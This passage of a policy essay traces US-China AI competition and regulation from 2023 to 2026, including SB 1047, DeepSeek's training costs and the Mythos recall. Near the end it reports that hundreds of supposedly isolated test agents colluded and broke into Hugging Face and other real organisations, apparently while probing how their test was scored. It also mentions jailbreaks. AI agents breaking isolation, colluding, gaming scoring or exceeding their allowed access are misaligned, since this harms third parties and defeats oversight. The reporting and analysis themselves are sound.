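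Chinese leaders also promoted domestic models. In late April the Politburo, the party's top policy-making body, called in a single sentence for developing general-purpose AI and paying attention to its risks. Beijing's city government promised developers computing power and better training data, while Shenzhen planned a group of AI investment funds worth 100 billion yuan. *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) reports that the government gave leading laboratories at companies such as Baidu and Tencent resources to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, but put little money into AI safety research.

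The rules still slowed companies down. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023 but couldn't open it to the general public until 31 August, after regulators had approved it. Google had released Bard to the public about six weeks after announcing it. Ernie Bot may not have been ready in March, so the rules may not explain the whole delay. But making a leading company wait for approval suggests that the Chinese government cared about more than catching up.

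### How far China shared the fear of disaster

Some Chinese scientists had worried about losing control of AI before 2022. Wen Gao, who runs a large AI laboratory and has lectured the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper in 2021 about machines that could improve themselves until they far surpassed people. It argued that the result would be catastrophic unless researchers developed safeguards. That year, an expert committee at the science ministry also called for AI to remain under human control. But China's first binding AI rules, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, dealt with online content.

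Sheehan thinks ChatGPT brought these concerns into the open. In June 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held a day of talks on the dangers of advanced AI, with leading Chinese and Western scientists. Andrew Yao, probably China's most respected computer scientist, began to speak about these dangers more often and more urgently. In an October paper, he and the policy scholar Xue Lan joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in warning of possible human extinction and asking big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Chinese academics often advise the government directly, so their opinions can carry more weight than those of company bosses.

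President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that same month, the day after the Americans tightened the chip controls. The short document addressed the fear of disaster by calling for AI to remain under human control, and it also objected to "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI development.

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a Chinese technical standard from early 2024 under which companies should watch for models able to deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. Companies should also suspend users who enter "illegal, unhealthy information" three times in a row or five times in a day, which is much easier to enforce. Wasil and Durgin collected only statements that acknowledged serious risks, so their examples show that influential people held such views, but not how many did.

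In July 2024 a major Chinese Communist Party policy document called for a system to oversee AI safety, listing it near natural disasters and threats to public health. An official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, but not loss of control. Sheehan concludes that Chinese leaders were taking AI safety more seriously but were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States. Party advisers often repeat an old slogan that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

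### China's answer to the safety institutes

The British and American institutes gave Chinese scientists and policy experts a model. After rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai put themselves forward, the China AI Safety and Development Association opened in February 2025, at an event alongside an international AI summit in Paris. Singer and colleagues describe it as a network of existing universities and research centres, centred on Tsinghua University in Beijing. This arrangement meant the government did not have to choose between the rival groups.

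The association's main job was to represent China abroad. The British and American institutes tested models themselves. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues saw few signs that the Chinese association would do the same, although some of its members already ran their own tests. They think the government probably supported it mostly to gain a place in international discussions. The people involved had stronger motives. Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humans had found a way to create a species far more powerful than themselves that would eliminate them if they did nothing.

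This somewhat supports Sunak's side of the argument over Bletchley. Singer and colleagues trace the association to the summit, which showed Chinese experts a new kind of institution and gave them a reason to ask for their own. But the association took more than a year to appear and couldn't make any Chinese company delay a dangerous model. The invitation helped people who were already worried, but it had little visible effect on how China regulated its developers.

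### What Chinese students thought

In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, China's two leading universities, many of whose graduates go on to influential jobs. Only 17% of the students thought AI could threaten humanity's existence, while 64% disagreed. In a 2023 American poll, 44% considered it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. The six-month worldwide pause proposed by the Future of Life Institute was supported by 35% of the students and opposed by 43%, whereas American polls had found between 51% and 61% in favour.

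Although 80% of the students expected AI to do more good than harm, 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate it. Their most common top worry about AI was surveillance and loss of privacy, which 27% put first. Existential risk received the second-most first-choice votes, which is odd given how few students thought AI threatened humanity. Some may have ranked it highly because it would be so terrible, even though they thought it unlikely.

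Of the students, 61% rejected the idea that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. They may have feared disaster enough to favour working with a rival, but cooperation was also the official line. The students had to give their WeChat accounts to receive payment, and Corvino and Li accept that some may have been wary of answering political questions honestly. The questions about extinction and the pause were less sensitive, so the low level of fear in those answers is more believable. Nobody asked the students whether they feared falling behind, and students at two elite universities can't represent the whole of China.

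### Three kinds of restriction

Some of the measures of 2023 simply bought speed, such as Shenzhen's funds and the American research programme. The restrictions can be sorted by what they do to the two risks:

| Kind | Chance of disaster | Chance of falling behind | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades speed for safety | Lower | Higher | Longer testing before release, the EU's duties for the most powerful models |
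| Serves both | Lower | Lower | Protecting model weights |
| Slows only the rival | Could go either way | Lower, at least for a while | Chip controls, limits on investment in China |

Most arguments about regulation and competition are about the first kind. The size of the sacrifice varies widely. Biden's reporting rules required some paperwork from developers, while the proposed pause would have delayed them by six months. China's approval process belongs here because it caused delay, but the government mostly gained political control from it and little protection against a catastrophe.

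Protecting weights clearly serves both purposes. Government safety institutes may too, because their testers can warn officials about dangerous abilities and give them a better idea of who is ahead. But an institute also slows developers down if they have to wait for its results before releasing a model.

Measures that slow only the rival can make a disaster less likely if they keep chips from a careless developer, or if the leading country uses its extra time for safety work. They can also make a disaster more likely if the rival responds by testing less. Defense Dossier notes that the American restrictions led Beijing to push harder for its own technology. This is the security dilemma again, because a step that made Washington feel safer gave China another reason to race.

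The American restrictions on China also had far more legal force than those on American developers. After October 2023, Nvidia couldn't sell an A800 to a Chinese company without a licence. Biden's executive order would not have stopped OpenAI from releasing a model that had failed its safety tests, as long as the company reported the results.

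## DeepSeek and the turn towards competition, 2024–2025

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill that went further than Biden's executive order and would have stopped companies from releasing dangerous models. Many of the leading AI companies are based in California, so a state law could have had much of the effect of a national one. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

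### What SB 1047 required

The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold Biden had used, at a cost of more than $100 million. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a developer would have had to:

- protect the model against theft, and be able to shut it down completely, before starting to train it
- publish a safety plan, including tests for "critical harm"
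- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harm
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours

Critical harm meant mass deaths from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass deaths, or at least $500 million of damage, from a cyber-attack on vital services or from crimes an AI committed with little human supervision. Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to do such things and the question was whether AI should make it easier.

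Ghaffary (2024) reported that OpenAI, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all had lobbyists working on the bill. OpenAI wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that federal rules would better protect America's lead. Wiener answered that the $100 million threshold exempted most start-ups. Staff of a California State Assembly committee said the required risk assessments broadly matched what the developers already claimed to do. After Wiener softened the bill, Anthropic decided that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

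In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill judged models by their size. He argued that a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. It would also apply strict standards to a large model doing something harmless. He warned that the bill might curtail innovation and noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, but he did not mention China. He agreed with Wiener that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

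Newsom therefore seems to have cared about competition mostly because he wanted to keep a successful industry in California. We can't judge from a public letter how much the lobbying influenced him, though he had said earlier that month that the bill might have a "chilling effect" on developers who share their models openly.

### A call for a new Manhattan Project

The argument about China was stronger in Washington. On 19 November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. MeriTalk reported that the first was for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work.

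The commission offered little evidence that China was running a programme of this kind. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, it called the two countries "neck and neck", but it was describing new technologies in general and added that the leader varied from one to another. The comparison with the 1940s is also awkward, because American scientists first pressed for an atomic bomb out of fear that Germany would build one, and the German effort turned out to be far behind.

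Congress didn't set up the project, but the commission had proposed it two months before DeepSeek's best-known model appeared, so DeepSeek can't have created the wish to race. Axios (2025) described a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China, at a time when neither Congress nor the new Trump administration planned to regulate AI companies much.

### What DeepSeek built

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China, owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer. In late December 2024 it released V3, a general chatbot model, and on 20 January 2025 it released R1, which works through a problem at length before answering. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) judged R1's performance comparable to that of o1, the model OpenAI had used to introduce this method in September 2024.

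Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explain how they did it. They gave V3 questions whose answers a computer could check, such as maths and programming problems. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and every answer received a reward *r*. They then scored each answer against the rest of its group:

*A* = (*r* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training made answers with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are correct, each correct answer has an *A* of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The model learned to reason longer and recheck its work, without copying worked solutions written by people.

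The first version's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. Its output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the team added examples of clear reasoning and further training to produce R1, which scored 79.8%. R1 couldn't use a search engine or a calculator, and it was only slightly better than V3 at software engineering.

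DeepSeek let anyone download R1's weights, and its chatbot was free. The chatbot also showed users the model's reasoning, which OpenAI hid in o1. Many people who tried R1 had never paid for o1 and were seeing a machine reason through a problem for the first time.

### What $5.6 million paid for

Reports that DeepSeek had trained its model for about $5.6 million caused much of the excitement. The figure comes from the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and covers V3, the model underneath R1. DeepSeek gave the cost of R1's extra training only in a later version of the R1 paper:

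| Stage | Hours of chip time | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| V3: learning to handle long texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| V3: final adjustments | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| R1: extra training | 147,000 | $0.29 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.87 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price for Nvidia's H800 chip. DeepSeek said plainly that the V3 figure left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes wages and the cost of buying the 2,048 chips. At a guess of $30,000 each, the chips alone would have cost about $61 million, eleven times the V3 figure.

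*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) supports DeepSeek's reported cost for V3's final training run, which some people had doubted. From V3's size and the amount of text used in training, the paper's formulas predict about 2.5 million hours of chip time, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. V3 therefore followed the known relationship between computing power and training. Training was cheap partly because V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each piece of text.

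*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* repeats a claim that V3 cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) makes a fairer comparison, between final training runs. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well as V3 or worse, took 30.84 million GPU-hours on better chips, eleven times as many as V3. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that one of the company's 2024 models cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which would make the gap smaller still. V3 was impressively cheap, but American companies were also cutting their costs.

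The 2022 export controls left the H800 with one weakness, its slow connections to other chips. DeepSeek's engineers largely overcame this by writing software that moved data between chips while the chips were still calculating, so the slow connections caused little delay. By then, the 2023 controls already covered the H800 too.

V3 also supports the argument about size that Newsom made when he vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have missed V3, one of the most capable models in the world, because training it took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, less than a thirtieth of the bill's computing threshold, and cost far less than the bill's other threshold of $100 million. A state agency could have lowered the computing threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold. The bill's supporters could reply that nobody had shown that V3 or R1 could cause mass deaths.

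### Why markets and Washington reacted

Investors paid little attention when V3 came out in December, or in the first days after R1. By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's free app had reached the top of Apple's American download chart. Nvidia's shares fell by 17% that day. Nvidia lost $589 billion in value, the biggest one-day loss in US stock market history, according to The Edge Singapore; the previous record was about $279 billion. The Nasdaq index, which includes many technology companies, fell by 3.1%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*.

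Investors feared that if good models needed fewer chips, Nvidia would sell fewer. But cheaper AI could also attract so many more users that total demand for chips would rise. Nvidia's shares recovered within months, and in July it became the first company worth $4 trillion.

In Washington, the alarm was about China. Politicians had hoped that the chip controls would keep Chinese companies well behind, but a little-known one now seemed to have caught up. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. In Zeng's account of the security dilemma, DeepSeek caused the kind of anxiety in America that ChatGPT had caused in China.

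Both sides of the debate over export controls on advanced chips used DeepSeek as evidence. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* cites DeepSeek's V3 model as proof that export controls can't completely prevent a country from building models close to the best. At a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, the policy researcher Lindsay Gorman argued that the controls were working. She quoted DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who had complained that his problem was never money but the ban on advanced chips. Both claims can be true, because export controls can slow a country's progress even if they don't stop it.

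### Had China caught up?

R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, but OpenAI had announced a newer model, o3, a month before R1 came out. On a test of fixing software bugs, o3 scored about 72% and R1 scored 49%. Most of the public had missed o3, so they compared R1 with o1, an older American model, and saw the two as equal.

Later measurements mostly showed China close behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that since 2023 the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months and a minimum of four. Stanford HAI reported that in tests where users compared two anonymous answers and chose the better one, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Ordinary users tend not to ask the hardest questions, so these tests can miss differences in difficult technical work.

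In September 2025, the US government's AI testing centre reported that the best American model it tested solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. The centre isn't neutral, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, but Epoch's result points the same way.

OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Guo and colleagues say they didn't deliberately include such outputs in V3's main training, but that the web pages they collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. If DeepSeek gained much from those answers, deliberately or not, its speed in catching up is weaker evidence that it could overtake, because a company that relies on distillation needs a stronger model to learn from.

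### Washington chooses speed

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1 and a week before the market fell. Republicans had promised the repeal in their election platform the previous summer. On 23 January he signed a replacement that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and asked officials for an action plan within 180 days.

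In February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". China signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. The meeting grew out of the one at Bletchley, where all three had signed a warning about catastrophic harm.

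The AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, followed on 23 July. It called for faster construction of data centres and power supplies, fewer regulations and more exports of American AI. But it also recommended research into understanding and controlling AI systems, tests of advanced models for national-security risks, and checks on customers who order synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a dangerous virus. The administration had dropped most of Biden's language about safety but kept some of the safety work itself.

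Congress meanwhile considered stopping the states from regulating AI. In May the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz led the effort in the Senate, where supporters argued that 50 sets of rules would help China. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The vote shows that senators wouldn't accept every proposal that came with a warning about China. It can't be read as a victory for the fear of disaster, because many opponents cared about protecting children or musicians, or about states' rights.

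Another attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in the autumn. Trump couldn't cancel state AI laws by executive order alone, but in December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that had them.

The dates limit what DeepSeek could have changed:

| Decision in 2025 | Could DeepSeek have influenced it? |
|---|---|
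| Repeal of Biden's order, 20 January | No, Republicans had promised it in 2024 |
| Order on AI "dominance", 23 January | Hardly, as the market shock came four days later |
| Vance's speech, 11 February | Perhaps in tone, but the policy was already set |
| House vote to block state laws, 22 May | Perhaps, by making the China argument more persuasive |
| Action Plan, 23 July | Some of its contents, though Trump had ordered it before the shock |

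The parts of the Action Plan most likely to reflect DeepSeek's influence are its support for American models that anyone can download, as DeepSeek's can be, and its call to test Chinese models for Communist Party propaganda. DeepSeek's effect on state policy was clearer but narrower. Within weeks of the shock, Texas, New York and Virginia banned its app from government devices, mainly because they feared that data would reach China.

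The DeepSeek case is only weak evidence that a rival's success pushes governments towards speed. American policy did favour speed in 2025, but Trump had already chosen that direction.

Chip policy also changed direction. In April, the administration restricted Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China, but it later agreed to let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell such chips in return for 15% of the revenue. In December, Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) quotes Amodei calling chip sales to China a way of "mortgaging our future as a country". AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, accepted controls on the most advanced chips but wanted other countries to build their AI on American technology. Amodei and Su agreed that the United States should stay ahead, but not on whether selling chips would help.

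### The fear of disaster persists

R1 gave people reasons to fear disaster too. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that users could trick it into giving dangerous instructions, such as plans for making explosives, and that its better reasoning could make such plans more workable. Anyone could also retrain the downloadable version to remove its safeguards. Amodei said that R1 had done worse than any other model Anthropic had tested at refusing to give information about biological weapons, although he didn't think it was dangerous yet. In the American debate, these concerns received far less attention than the model's price and Chinese origin.

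When Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, he asked leading researchers to advise the state, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. They recommended that companies disclose more about their safety work, and Wiener added such requirements to a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

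| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Be able to shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Hire outside auditors | Yes | No |
| Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |

An earlier version of SB 53 was somewhat stronger. To address opponents' concerns, legislators dropped yearly audits that would have started in 2030 and raised the annual revenue at which a developer faces the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Anthropic supported the bill. SB 53 requires a company to publish its precautions but lets the company decide whether they are good enough.

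In June, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it much closer to California's SB 53 and signed it in December, days after Trump's order against state AI laws. Both states acted on the fear of disaster, but only after dropping most of the provisions that would have slowed companies down.

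On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The ban went much further than the six-month pause proposed in 2023. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the extinction statement, didn't sign this one, which called for a ban on something they were trying to build.

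### Is China a convenient excuse?

Critics accuse AI companies of using competition with China to avoid regulation. *AI Arms Race 2.0*, by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, argues that if the United States is in a race, companies can present any rule they dislike as helping China, and can also ask for public money. The institute says industry used this argument against a federal privacy law, a set of competition laws in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion article in Responsible Statecraft, adds that most breakthroughs in AI come from companies, whereas governments ran the nuclear arms race. Officials therefore rely on companies that benefit from a race for information about its progress.

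In March 2025, companies sent the White House suggestions for the Action Plan. OpenAI warned that DeepSeek showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. It asked the government to protect companies from state AI laws and to let them train on copyrighted material, arguing that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use such data and Americans couldn't. Google also asked for federal rules that would override state ones and for more freedom to use copyrighted work. Both companies faced copyright lawsuits and would have gained from these changes whether or not China was a threat.

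A company can have selfish reasons for saying something true, though. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a real conflict in which American technology controls provoke China, whose response leads Washington to go further. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that the two governments invest so heavily because AI could greatly increase a state's power. The chip controls also cost Nvidia a great deal of business, and AI Now itself calls the arms race a "double-edged sword" for such companies. These controls would be unlikely if the industry had invented the race as an excuse.

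Anthropic is a useful test case because it warns about China and also supports some regulation. Its own submission asked for tighter chip controls and government testing of advanced models, and Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year ban on state laws. In September 2025 the company stopped serving businesses under Chinese control, even outside China, and estimated this would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. By CSET's standard of costly signals, this is fairly good evidence that its concern is sincere, although chip controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

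Even a company that sincerely warns about China must still show that a particular law would help China, which means showing how long the law would delay the company and how that delay compares with its lead. A company could have made this case against SB 1047, which could have kept a finished model off the market for months. The case is much harder to make against SB 53, because large developers had already promised to publish safety plans. OpenAI's copyright argument is plausible in principle, because losing access to much of its training data could do real damage, but the government could also protect that access by making companies pay for the data.

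## 2026: agents that broke into real systems and calls for a slowdown

By the end of 2025, California and New York had laws that mostly required AI companies to describe their precautions. In June 2026 the federal government went much further, forcing Anthropic to withdraw its two best models for almost three weeks. In July the public learned that AI systems had broken into real companies' computers during tests. By September some of the people building these systems were asking for AI development to slow down.

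### One model, two readings

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it thought too dangerous to offer to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic let eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. In the same announcement, it called the model's hacking ability another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead" in AI.

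A company can gain from making its product sound powerful, so outside tests matter. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes puzzles in which a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

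With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The practice networks were also easier targets than many real ones, because nobody was defending them and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but couldn't say how it would do against good defences.

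The model's successors soon made these doubts less reassuring. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, a newer version completed all of AISI's simulations. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded even the faster estimate, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

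Unlike ChatGPT, Mythos was available to hardly anyone. Most people learned what it could do from Anthropic, testers and alarmed officials, so their fear depended more on whom they believed.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented Anthropic's Mythos model as both a risk and an advantage within days. In the week it was announced, he and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting about its cyber risks, according to Reuters' *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (Curtis, 2026) reports that he then told a business audience the model would keep America ahead of China, which he said was three to six months behind in AI. These two views are consistent, because the ability to break into a bank's systems makes a model both frightening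 and valuable to a government.

The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* relays a Bloomberg report that Chinese officials feared Mythos could become an offensive cyber weapon and resented having no access to it. Anthropic had limited access so that defenders could get ahead of attackers. To Beijing, this could look like America keeping a weapon and strengthening its own defences, although many of the repaired programs also run in China. Some Chinese commentators were more sympathetic. One quoted in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* thought that publicising the threat would encourage people to defend themselves, while releasing the model might start a chain of disasters.

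### Trump's order loses sixty days

The White House had resisted regulation largely because of China, as GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation* explained. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had warned that any rules could hold American companies back. After Mythos appeared, officials began planning some oversight, though Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that they still considered beating China an existential priority.

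A draft executive order invited companies to show new models to the government before release. Participation would be voluntary, and concern about models like Mythos had prompted the plan, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026). On 21 May, Trump called off the signing hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead, according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026).

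Trump signed the order on 2 June, according to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), but it was weaker than the May draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the two texts. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, and the final order allowed up to 30. It also ruled out compulsory licences, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) noted. In the opening lines of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump credits America's lead partly to its refusal to "stifle" innovation with heavy regulation.

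The cut from 90 days to 30 suggests how much the fear of falling behind influenced the White House. If Bessent was right about the size of the lead, a 90-day wait would have used up between half of it and all of it, and a 30-day wait between a sixth and a third. The actual loss would be smaller, because a company can keep developing its next model while officials test the last one.

### The recall of June

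On 11 June the Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on AI with "American Dominance" in its title. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, argued that the United States couldn't let China or any other adversary gain an edge. Another Republican, Jim Banks, thought no contest mattered more for America's future. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that members of both parties wanted the country to keep its lead.

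The next day the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The two share an underlying system, but Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to Fable and released it to the public. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the department had sent the order.

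Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company said the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Anthropic argued that no company could release a new leading model if officials applied the same standard to everyone. It had a commercial interest in saying so, but AISI and other testers failed to find a jailbreak that worked generally, which gives its account some support.

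Critics said the order weakened the country's position in the AI race. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who was baffled that the same administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China and deny Britain the best models. The AI critic Gary Marcus expected the order to persuade Chinese-born researchers at American companies to go home. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, had less sympathy for Anthropic and argued that a government will eventually believe a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon.

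The government eased its controls in stages. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI announced at the same time that it had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and tell the government about malicious use, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic also offered to let federal testers examine future models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity.

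Unlike chip controls, which slow a rival, the recall slowed an American company without restricting its Chinese competitors. Sacks warned on X that the United States was departing from Trump's winning strategy "at our peril". Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American ones on cybersecurity in two security evaluations. If so, the recall withheld abilities that adversaries could get elsewhere.

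A government committed to speed had still chosen caution, at least for a few weeks. Some observers saw the order as another punishment for Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That feud may have made the order harsher, but it doesn't easily explain why officials also asked OpenAI to wait. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026), published in the law and policy journal *Just Security*, criticizes the administration's reasoning and describes a government that had removed oversight in 2025 and was now "fumbling toward" ever more drastic powers.

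The two fears also became harder to separate in June. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was only months away. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), officials said the fast rise of cheap Chinese and Japanese models helped explain the urgency. A rival's progress can therefore also raise the fear of disaster, because it gives more people access to dangerous abilities. Bessent expressed the more familiar fear of falling behind that month, calling China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article on the website of Senator Jim Banks' office.

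### The break-ins

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers, disclosed an attack that had taken place between 11 and 13 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried it out. An *agent* is an AI system that works through a task by itself, using software tools as a person would. OpenAI had been testing these agents' hacking skills and had not meant them to access a real company's systems.

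METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. That motive is much less sinister than a wish to harm people, but the agents still broke into Hugging Face's systems.

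On 30 July Anthropic admitted that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. Chen (2026) notes in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* that the company had found a fourth case by 9 September. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites.

### Why an accident is a different signal

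When AISI tested Mythos, people told the model to attack. The danger was that someone hostile might do the same with a real target. A government can reduce that danger by limiting who gets the model, and it may also see a reason to stay ahead of hostile countries. But limiting access does little to prevent an accident in the developer's own laboratory, and the company with the most advanced agents may even be the first to have an accident.

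In the earlier illustration with invented numbers, a new capability raises both losses, while an accident raises *d*, the chance of a disaster. An accident suggests that precautions work less well than people had assumed, but it is weak evidence about whether a rival is close.

The break-in at Hugging Face could raise fear of falling behind as well as fear of disaster, because hundreds of agents working together is an impressive feat. A competitor could read METR's findings and decide that OpenAI's agents were dangerous, or that its own agents needed to be as capable.

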